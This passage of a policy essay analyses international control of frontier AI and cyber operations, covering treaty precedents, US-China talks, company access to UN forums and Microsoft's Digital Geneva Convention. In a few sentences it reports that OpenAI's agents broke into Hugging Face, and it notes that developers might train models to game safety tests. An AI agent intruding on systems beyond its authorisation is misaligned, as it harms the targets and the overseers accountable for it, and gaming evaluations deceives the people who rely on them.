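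The OPCW cannot simply extend its inspections to AI models that might help someone make a chemical weapon. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW has 193 member states and relevant expertise, but no power to make a company in San Francisco disclose its test results or consult inspectors before a release. The Chemical Weapons Convention does forbid anyone to assist in making chemical weapons, so a developer that knowingly helped could already be committing a crime under national law. Sofi wants laws that require developers to submit their weapons-related tests to an outside body. Companies would otherwise design and judge the tests themselves, and their safety staff answer to managers who also want to sell the model.

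### Private spacecraft

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 puts the duty on the home state more directly. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space activities for governments. The United States wanted to allow companies such as AT&T, whose Telstar satellite relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962. Under the compromise in Article VI, private companies can operate in space, but states bear international responsibility for them and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision".

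This changes the ordinary rule on state responsibility. The United States is responsible for a private American satellite even if no official instructed the operator, and it can break the treaty just by failing to supervise the company. A separate 1972 convention makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Governments with private launch companies therefore have a financial reason to license them and require insurance.

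The treaty has no international inspectorate for satellites, so the home state does most of the checking. In 2017, Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate four very small satellites. The regulator refused because it doubted that others could track them. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The United States enforced its rules even though the launch took place abroad, but only after the satellites were in orbit, and Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case.

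Few states could reach space in 1967, which made the Outer Space Treaty easier to agree on. Few can develop frontier AI now, so an AI treaty would have a similar advantage. But other states cannot see what a data centre is computing the way they could see a launch. States also accepted responsibility for private companies' activities in space when there was little private industry to object and they expected to carry out most launches themselves. Under a similar AI treaty, the United States would have to accept responsibility for the conduct of some of the world's most valuable companies.

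The US government must authorise and supervise SpaceX's satellites under a treaty, but no treaty requires it to supervise the models that the company's AI division trains.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an appeal for international control of frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed it, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Türkiye.

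They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by testers with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

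On the first request, companies can promise to test their models, but only a government can make the tests mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring them. Their appeal is also non-binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

If the signatories turned their request into a treaty, it would bind the governments that joined. It would not reach OpenAI or Anthropic, because the United States, where both are based, did not sign the appeal and opposes the idea behind it. In his speech to the UN that month, Trump promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

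The later steps are missing too. Federal testing is voluntary, so a developer that skipped it would pay no penalty.

The EU could bypass the American government by requiring independent testing of models sold in Europe, although a developer could still use or sell the model elsewhere. The European Commission's president and leaders from eight EU countries signed the appeal. The Netherlands could also withhold the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines, but that would start a much larger dispute, and no signatory has proposed it.

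Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb would also prefer a body of that kind inside the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects it just because it is tied to the UN. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 will take up the subject.

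A smaller forum might make agreement easier, and the United States belongs to both groups, but the problem of consent would remain. Britain, France and Italy did not sign either, so the G7 is divided even without counting the United States.

Other governments want to start with less demanding commitments. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change. Under a framework convention, states usually accept general aims first and negotiate detailed duties later. This might bring in more states, but it would not affect developers until a later agreement and a national law followed.

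### China's position and the talks with Washington

China did not sign the appeal, but it supports a role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also attacked Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. He said countries should be free to choose AI products according to their own needs.

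That position serves China's interests. A UN framework would give it a voice in rules that might otherwise come from Washington or Brussels, and free choice of products would help Chinese companies sell abroad. Supporting a global framework also carries little risk for China while the United States is blocking one. No one has yet tested whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors examine an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

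China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who normally deal with economic matters, led the two sides.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which relays the White House account, both report the agreement on the channel. The Americans also announced that both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese kept calling it AI.

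Trump played down the deal and told reporters why he did not want deeper cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

An incident channel could still be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. It is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked who would sit at each end of the line and whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

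A hotline between Washington and Beijing also depends on domestic law. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could warn Beijing only after the developer had noticed and told American officials. Unless the law requires developers to report quickly, the two governments might have no information to share, even with a working hotline.

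Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military action autonomously. He said that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

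VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included that understanding in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also have not defined what makes an operation "major" or how much a person must do to count as involved.

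Even so, this is the most specific AI rule to come out of the talks, and it applies to armed forces. Each president could carry it out by ordering his commanders to comply, much as he could order them not to attack hospital networks. A rule requiring OpenAI or DeepSeek to test a model would need laws and inspectors that the two leaders have not discussed in public.

Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. If they do, their testers may learn something, but a developer would remain free to ignore the results. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

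Trump's view of regulation is hard to determine. The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* quotes him at the summit opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the same sentence with "robust" instead of "globalist". Only the first version would allow for national rules. On the same day, Fox News reported that Trump had said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

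### Could two governments be enough?

There is a good argument that AI should be easier to govern internationally than cyber. An agreement on destructive cyberattacks would need at least three dozen governments, while an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing might cover almost all frontier developers. Belfield expects governance to focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies, whose training runs need huge, visible infrastructure.

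Under one proposal, states would start with national rules and link them later. Companies would first notify their government of a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment or even wait for approval. Governments would also set security standards, monitor large data centres and eventually decide whether models may be released. An international agency could then harmonise the national systems and check them. The advantage of this order is that domestic law would already exist when states sign a treaty.

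Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a stricter agreement that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He assumes that China and all NATO members sign, but a few states with weaker AI stay out. He also assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The small number of states with leading AI companies also has a disadvantage, because each refusal matters more. Hospitals would face fewer attackers if 30 of the 37 states with cyber units stopped attacking them, even if the other seven refused. But if the United States refused a limit on frontier training, the limit would not cover most of the leading companies. China would then have little reason to restrain its own developers, and American officials would argue against restraining theirs if China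 refused.

The American lead in AI could make the US either less or more willing to engage with China. Finke assumes the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Trump treats the lead as a reason not to cooperate closely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks confidence in that lead also makes Trump more willing to hold talks. Chan still considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

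Even if both governments agreed, they could not recall weights that developers had already published. An agreement between two states would therefore work better for the newest models than for abilities that had already spread.

Developers might also move work abroad. Chinese companies already rent computing power outside China, so in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to require licences for advanced chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington can thus use chip controls to regulate activity well beyond its borders, but it had to extend its rules to five more countries to close one gap.

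Moving a whole frontier developer would be much harder than renting a data centre. The developer would need a new supply of chips, and its home state could forbid it to export its models. The risk of a move grows if a third state wants to attract the industry and has its own chips. Because of this risk, Finke recommends letting members leave an agreement on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. That is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. The short notice would reassure governments afraid of falling behind, but it would give companies less reason to believe the limit would last.

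Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limit, whether or not they had dealt with the underlying danger. For instance, if the condition were a score on a safety test, developers could train their models specifically for it. The two governments would need testers who could recognise this, and neither would be likely to accept the other's word.

A US president also cannot join a treaty alone, because two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. The president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can abandon them, and they do not automatically create duties for companies. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that the president could not make Texas follow an international court's ruling when Congress had not turned the underlying treaty duty into domestic law.

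Existing export controls might bind developers more quickly, as they did with Fable 5, but no court has tested that use of the law. China would have to extend its registration rules to models that companies use only internally.

A government can also revoke a domestic rule after others have made plans around it. Belfield based his proposal partly on Biden's order requiring reports on the largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order four months later.

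## Companies in UN negotiations on cyber and AI

Governments negotiating a rule for AI developers could ask the developers which tests are practical and where someone trying to cheat would look for gaps. Whether a company can speak at the UN depends on the forum. Russia kept Microsoft out of formal UN cyber meetings in 2022, but in November 2026 a Microsoft executive briefed the Security Council, where Russia has a permanent seat.

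In the UN's work on cyber and AI, governments let companies speak or submit papers in some forums, but they negotiate the text themselves and do not need companies' agreement to settle it. The results do not bind companies directly.

### How a company gets into the cyber talks

The access rules of the Global Mechanism, which UNODA publishes, offer two ways in. A non-governmental organisation that has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council only has to tell the secretariat that it wants to attend. That status is for non-profit organisations, so a company must go through the non-objection procedure:

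1. The company applies during a yearly window and describes its purpose and its relevant work.
2. Any member state may object. It has to tell the chair, but it can keep its reasons to itself.
3. The chair passes on whatever the objecting state has disclosed to all the members, and spends up to three months trying to settle the matter informally.
4. If nobody objected, the company receives accreditation for the rest of the five-year cycle. If somebody did, the members can still admit the company, but only by consensus.

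Consensus includes the objecting state, which can therefore block the company a second time. The chair may keep consulting, but a determined government can wait out the consultations. The rules encourage states to use objections "judiciously" but set no penalty for those that do not.

Accredited organisations may attend the plenaries and review conferences and speak in a session set aside for them. The chair can also let them speak at other points, after the states, if time remains. They must keep to technical matters and stay "apolitical", which makes it difficult to discuss who was behind an attack on a hospital, for example. Organisations without accreditation can send in papers and join the chair's informal consultations between plenaries.

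The two thematic groups are more open because they count as informal meetings, so an objection does not keep a company out. Much of the detailed discussion of critical infrastructure should happen there, but the plenary makes the decisions. According to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), Russia, supported by Iran, insisted at the organisational session in March 2026 that the groups' work, including their dealings with stakeholders, should also be consensus-based and state-driven. If other governments accepted that, a single government might be able to close the groups to companies as well.

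### The objections of 2022 and 2026

States in the second Open-Ended Working Group argued for months about access for non-state organisations before agreeing on a similar procedure in April 2022. That July, Russia objected to 27 organisations, including Microsoft, and Ukraine objected to five Russian ones. Microsoft was already helping to defend Ukraine's networks, so Russia had reason to see the company as a participant in the conflict.

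States raised more objections in 2026. A speaker for a UN youth constituency told the July plenary that states had objected to more than 60 organisations, including universities and technical bodies, without giving reasons. That count comes from an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), and no official total is public.

Days earlier, 37 organisations and experts had protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They wrote that a single state, which they did not name, had raised a large majority of the objections, against organisations in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. Russia's record in 2022 and its position in March make it the obvious suspect but do not prove it was responsible. Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord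 signed the statement, but this does not establish that either was on the list.

No public record shows that a state withdrew an objection at the July session or afterwards. Chatham House's representative told the plenary that many people who work on these issues had been denied accreditation. The youth speaker thanked the chair, Egriselda López, for a 1 June letter about participation. If her consultations began around then, the three months ended in early September. She does not have to report on the consultations until the next plenary, in 2027.

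Fourteen accredited organisations spoke in July, for four minutes each. They included Access Now; ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses; and FIRST, an association of 874 incident response teams in 118 countries. Only a few were businesses, including IMQ Intuity, an Italian security firm, and Developing Capacity, a consultancy. No maker of a major operating system, cloud service or frontier AI model spoke.

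IMQ Intuity's representative said the firm had learned from hundreds of simulated attacks to worry less about single flaws and more about how technology, staff and suppliers depend on one another. This advice is sensible but general. A government drafting guidance on patching would learn more from Microsoft, which can see how quickly its customers install patches.

### Should companies be in the room?

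Governments that want companies kept out can point to the eleven norms, which are promises by states. Voters did not elect Microsoft's board and cannot remove it. Companies also bring their home states' interests. Most of the largest technology firms are American, so opening the meetings to them could mean more American voices.

The same concern applies to Russia's stakeholders. MGIMO, a university that belongs to the Russian foreign ministry, was among the 14 speakers in July. Its representative argued that binding treaties would achieve more than voluntary norms, which is also the Russian government's position.

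These are good reasons to deny companies a vote, which the Global Mechanism does not give them anyway, but weaker reasons to deny a company four minutes to speak. A better argument for caution is that small delegations with few experts of their own often rely on companies and technical bodies. The signatories of the joint statement cite this reliance as a reason for access, but a diplomat who relies on Microsoft to explain software flaws may also come to share its view of who should pay for them. Requiring speakers to declare their interests, and hearing from several of them, would address this problem more directly than an unexplained veto.

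The argument for including companies in the negotiations is that they run the systems and hold much of the evidence. On 24 November 2026 Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft vice-president, told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. He cited company data from 165 trillion security signals a day, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026).

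If Humphries is right, governments may need to rethink how they report flaws. The US government allows itself seven working days to tell a software maker about a flaw, which would be too long if somebody else had just found the same one. His figure also needs checking, because Microsoft sells security products and outsiders cannot examine most of the data behind the figure.

Humphries could speak because the Security Council has different rules and may invite anyone it considers competent to inform it. Such an invitation is a procedural decision, which needs nine of the 15 votes and which permanent members cannot veto, so Russia could not block a Microsoft briefing there on its own.

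### AI developers at the Security Council

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the few companies leading the AI race could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood. He considered better ways of testing for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws the most useful next step (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). At a Council debate in September 2025, the briefers were the secretary-general and two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

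France convened another meeting with the developers on 23 September 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* cites one source who said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited, but that plans might change. By the day of the meeting, The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* listed only Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Reports after the meeting name the same four people and no Chinese developer.

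The Council therefore heard about Chinese AI from an American company, Hugging Face. Delangue described how a Chinese model had helped the company against OpenAI's agents, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A Chinese developer could have told the Council whether it tests its models for the dangers that Altman and Amodei described, which the heads of Chinese labs have said little about in public.

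Amodei made the most detailed requests. He wanted narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also asked for common standards to test models for misuse and loss of control, and for evaluation methods that keep up with the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he called for verification and for international reporting of serious incidents.

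Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them. An OpenAI executive had told reporters the day before that he would urge leaders to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and for companies' safeguards. Delangue called for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. He was more worried about a few companies and countries holding powerful AI than about powerful AI itself, and recommended open-source models as a remedy.

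Bengio went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A testing standard specifies how developers should measure a danger, whereas a licensing authority can refuse them permission to build or release a model. None of the three executives' reported requests would clearly have given a government that power over their companies.

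Each executive's proposals also suit his business to some extent. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it would benefit from their wider use. Anthropic already forbids customers to use Claude for biological weapons, so a ban that applied to everyone would be a small burden. But Amodei also asked for verification and incident reporting, which would be more expensive and embarrassing for developers, and this makes his testimony harder to dismiss as lobbying.

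Company testimony has a different role in AI than in cyber. Microsoft is mainly a witness to others' conduct when it speaks about attacks by states, although it also has software to sell. When OpenAI speaks about frontier AI, it describes its own conduct and advises on rules it would have to follow. It knows best what its models can do, and it has a strong interest in how governments respond.

### The Global Dialogue and the commission

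When the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said that the EU had consistently prioritized including stakeholders as well as governments in the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Companies may therefore contribute to the discussion, which moves from Geneva to New York for its second session in May 2027. Under the Assembly's plan, the co-chairs then consult governments on common understandings, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that stage, companies can only try to persuade the negotiating governments.

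Some governments may struggle to attend. In November Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the New York session. OpenAI can pay its own travel costs, so formally equal access might still favour companies over poorer states.

Chief executives sit alongside heads of state on the new AI for Good Global Commission. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats the commission as a sign that corporate leaders now have an established place in AI diplomacy. It also gives an example from outside the UN. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit in Évian, where they discussed regulation with the leaders over a working lunch.

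A chief executive at such a lunch gets more attention from a president than 14 organisations get from a UN plenary in an hour. The lunch is also less transparent, because private conversations between executives and leaders usually leave no record of what anyone asked for, whereas the cyber plenary's stakeholder session has a public, if imperfect, transcript. Governments would still need to adopt any rule that came out of these conversations.

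### The November vote on AI governance

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development issues, voted on a Russian draft resolution on AI. No company had a vote, although AI companies were part of the subject. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which does not cover military uses of AI. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), it reaffirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

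The draft passed by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted for it, while the United States and the EU objected. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, whereas EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. With 47 abstentions, the total would be 183, close to the totals for two other votes that EconoTimes lists from the same meeting. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for one of those votes, so it may have repeated the number by mistake. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

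Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the sponsors of Russia's UN resolution on AI development had stressed the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without certain countries and corporations dictating to them. CNews presents the Western votes as resistance to the language on monopolies and sharing technology.

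Western delegates gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked other states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

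Delegates do not always give their real reasons, but it seems unlikely that all 57 states would reject a general warning about monopoly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council in September that power over AI should not end up with one company or country. The disagreement is over the remedy. The Russian draft encourages wider access for developing countries, Delangue wants open models, and the US government wants allies to share in the benefits of American technology. A resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, so it could not require OpenAI to share a model.

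### What being heard has changed

| Forum | How a company gets in | What it can do there | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism plenary | Accreditation, which any state can block | Speak in the stakeholder session, and after states if time allows | Member states, by consensus |
| Global Mechanism thematic groups | Informal access, even after an objection | Join the discussion | Member states, later, in the plenary |
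| Security Council | Invitation | Brief the members | Its 15 members, five of which can veto a resolution |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Participation as a relevant stakeholder | Join the discussion | Governments, in later consultations |
| Second Committee | No seat | Lobby delegations | Member states, by majority vote |

Companies have had little visible effect on the UN's cyber rules. Government-appointed experts wrote the eleven norms, and the working groups that followed added no new ones, whether or not companies attended. Giving companies better access might have improved the guidance on carrying out the norms, but it probably would not have stopped Russia from launching NotPetya.

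AI developers have received more attention but achieved little more. Clark asked for better ways to test models in 2023, and Amodei was still asking for common testing standards three years later. The executives' appeal did not change the US government's opposition to global control of AI.

The September briefing made it easier for governments that already wanted regulation to argue for it, because the companies they wanted to regulate had just done so themselves. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were right to say that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

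Hugging Face may have contributed more by disclosing a cyberattack than by attending the Council. Delangue told the Council that the company was the first to make public an attack by autonomous agents. It did so without waiting for a UN invitation, and gave governments a real case to discuss rather than a hypothetical one. Altman and Amodei can likewise argue in Washington for mandatory testing and incident reporting, which Congress could impose on their companies.

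## The Digital Geneva Convention, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and the Paris Call

Microsoft has no vote at the UN, so in 2017 it began seeking other ways to establish rules against cyberattacks by states. It asked governments for a treaty, the Digital Geneva Convention. It then persuaded other technology companies to make their own commitments in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, and it backed the Paris Call, a French declaration signed by both governments and companies.

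The proposed Digital Geneva Convention would have bound the governments that run most large offensive cyber programmes, so it was potentially the most useful of the three initiatives and the hardest to achieve. Companies could sign the Tech Accord without government approval, but they could make commitments only about their own conduct. Both governments and companies supported the Paris Call, whose text had to be general enough for all of them to accept.

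### A treaty for peacetime

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention on 14 February 2017 at the RSA Conference, a security-industry gathering in San Francisco. *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (Smith, 2017) describes cyberspace as a battlefield made up of private property, where companies respond first when a state attacks. SecurityWeek called the proposal a "popularized re-working" of a June 2016 paper by Scott Charney, another Microsoft executive.

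Smith's model was the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime and binds 196 countries, according to MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* He wanted similar protection in peacetime because the attacks that worried him, such as North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, had happened without a war.

Microsoft set out its demands the same day in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). States would promise not to attack the private sector or critical infrastructure, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would help companies detect and recover from attacks, and would have to report software flaws to the makers rather than "stockpile, sell or exploit them".

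Three policy papers followed in April. One of them, Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace*, turned the demands into ten clauses, under which states would:

- leave alone systems that people's safety depends on, such as hospitals and electricity companies, and systems whose failure could damage the world economy, such as financial records and cloud services;
- not hack the accounts of journalists or of citizens involved in elections, and not steal trade secrets to help their own companies;
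- not put secret entrances, or "backdoors", into mass-market products, and adopt a clear policy on software flaws with a strong mandate to report them;
- hold back in developing cyber weapons, keep the weapons secure, stop them from spreading, and limit operations that could cause mass damage to civilian infrastructure;
- help companies respond to attacks, and leave emergency response teams free to work.

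The clause on software flaws was weaker than what Smith had asked for in February. A government with a strong mandate to report flaws could still keep some of them, and the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process might have satisfied the clause. Microsoft also assumed that states would keep building cyber weapons, since it asked them to make the weapons "limited, precise, and not reusable". EternalBlue did not meet the last condition, since attackers reused it within weeks of the leak.

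### Naming the attacker

A state that could plausibly deny its attacks would lose little by breaking such a treaty. Microsoft therefore wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was behind them. In February Smith compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and said it should include experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

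By April, Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* had given governments a smaller role. The private sector would lead the organisation, which could consult government experts, but no government could veto a report. It would take only major cases, such as attacks on power and water, the systems that settle payments between banks, or the servers that translate internet names into addresses. Other experts would review its findings, and governments would decide how to respond.

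Microsoft had first suggested such a body in 2016. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that the company anticipated the objection that governments might not want to let outsiders make politically important findings. A private body would not need their permission, but it would lack some of the best evidence, such as intercepted messages and informants' reports.

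The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, describes a similar plan from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, for a consortium of technical and policy experts from outside government. Technology companies would still have conflicts of interest, because they would be investigating attacks on their own products and the suspects would often be governments that buy from them.

Nobody has built the organisation as Microsoft proposed it. The closest equivalent is the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which started in 2019 with money from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation. It helps humanitarian groups defend themselves against cyberattacks and documents the harm those attacks cause. Governments and security firms still name attackers separately, each using its own evidence.

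### Digital Switzerland

Smith also wanted technology companies to become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland" that would protect customers everywhere and refuse to help any government attack them. His slogan was "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". He compared the industry's task to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which governments had needed in 1949 because they could not protect civilians by themselves.

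Microsoft had a fairly broad idea of defence. A state-linked hacking group had been registering internet domains with names that resembled Microsoft's, so the company got orders from a US federal court to take them over. It then sent the traffic to a "sinkhole", a server it controlled, so that data from infected computers no longer reached the attackers. By February 2017 it had taken down 60 domains in 49 countries this way. The court's permission distinguishes this from hack back, in which a company also interferes with an attacker's equipment.

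The law journal comment *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention* describes Digital Switzerland as perhaps the part of the plan most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can agree on them.

The war in Ukraine has since tested how neutral a company can be. Microsoft helped defend Ukraine's networks, which fits Smith's promise to protect customers under attack. In March 2022 it also suspended new sales in Russia, which is harder to reconcile with protecting customers everywhere. Russia's objection to Microsoft at the UN suggests that an attacker will not see a company that opposes it as neutral, even if the company treats all customers alike.

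### Why no treaty followed

No government put Smith's treaty forward for negotiation, and a company cannot open treaty negotiations itself. The timing was also bad. In June 2017, four months after the speech, the UN's fifth Group of Governmental Experts ended without a report because its members disagreed about how existing international law applies to cyber operations. A new treaty would have required the same governments to agree on harder questions.

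Critics first pointed out that states value their ability to carry out cyberattacks. When Smith spoke, Windows still contained the flaw behind EternalBlue, which the NSA had used for years. A state that accepted his February terms would have had to give up all such tools, with no reliable way to check that its rivals had done the same.

Smith answered that every government, whatever its politics, needs technology it can trust. He also had a precedent in the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, a principle the G20 endorsed two months later. But Smith was asking the United States to give up things its agencies did, while it had given up little in the 2015 deal because it had always said that its agencies did not spy for American companies.

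The Geneva analogy also has weak points. The Fourth Geneva Convention mostly protects civilians who are in an enemy's hands, for example under occupation. Detailed treaty rules against attacking civilians came later, in a 1977 protocol, and they also apply to cyber operations in war. Smith's treaty would have covered peacetime, when a destructive attack on another state may already be illegal but spying mostly is not. Some of his clauses would have restricted ordinary espionage, which states have never agreed to ban.

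Microsoft acknowledged that no agreement is perfect, but said that the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons had still done good. It was also willing to start with less than a convention. When the G7 countries adopted a voluntary declaration on state behaviour in April 2017, Smith (2017) called it "an encouraging step forward". By December, a post on Microsoft's blog, listed on its campaign page, had recommended norms as a way to make progress towards the convention.

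Others objected to Microsoft proposing the treaty, because it would have protected the company's products and sales and moved some of the blame for insecure software from the companies that write it to the governments that exploit it. After the WannaCry attack in May 2017, Smith blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. Critics replied that Microsoft had already prepared a patch for Windows XP, an old version, but had offered it only to organisations that paid for extended support. It released the patch to everyone once the attack was under way. The delay probably made little difference to the damage, since most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, but it was inconsistent with Microsoft's call for patches for all.

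A commercial motive does not make the proposal wrong. Microsoft's customers also wanted fewer attacks. After the NotPetya attack six weeks later, Maersk had to rebuild roughly 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, according to Bogaciov's *Going on the offensive* (2026), an article for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord.

Microsoft's government contracts are a more serious problem for Digital Switzerland. In October 2018, after some employees had objected to military work, Smith wrote that the company would keep selling its technology to the US military and take part in the debate about its proper use. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Selling computing to an army is different from helping it hack, but a cloud provider can rarely see what a military customer is planning on its servers, so it may be unable to tell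 whether it is keeping its promise.

### The treaties on offer now

States have since agreed on a binding UN treaty against cybercrime, which is much easier for them than agreeing to limit their own hacking. More than 70 states signed the UN Cybercrime Treaty in Vietnam in October 2025. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord and human rights groups opposed it because of its broad scope and the risk that authoritarian governments would misuse it. Negotiations on an additional protocol that could add more offences are due to start in January 2027.

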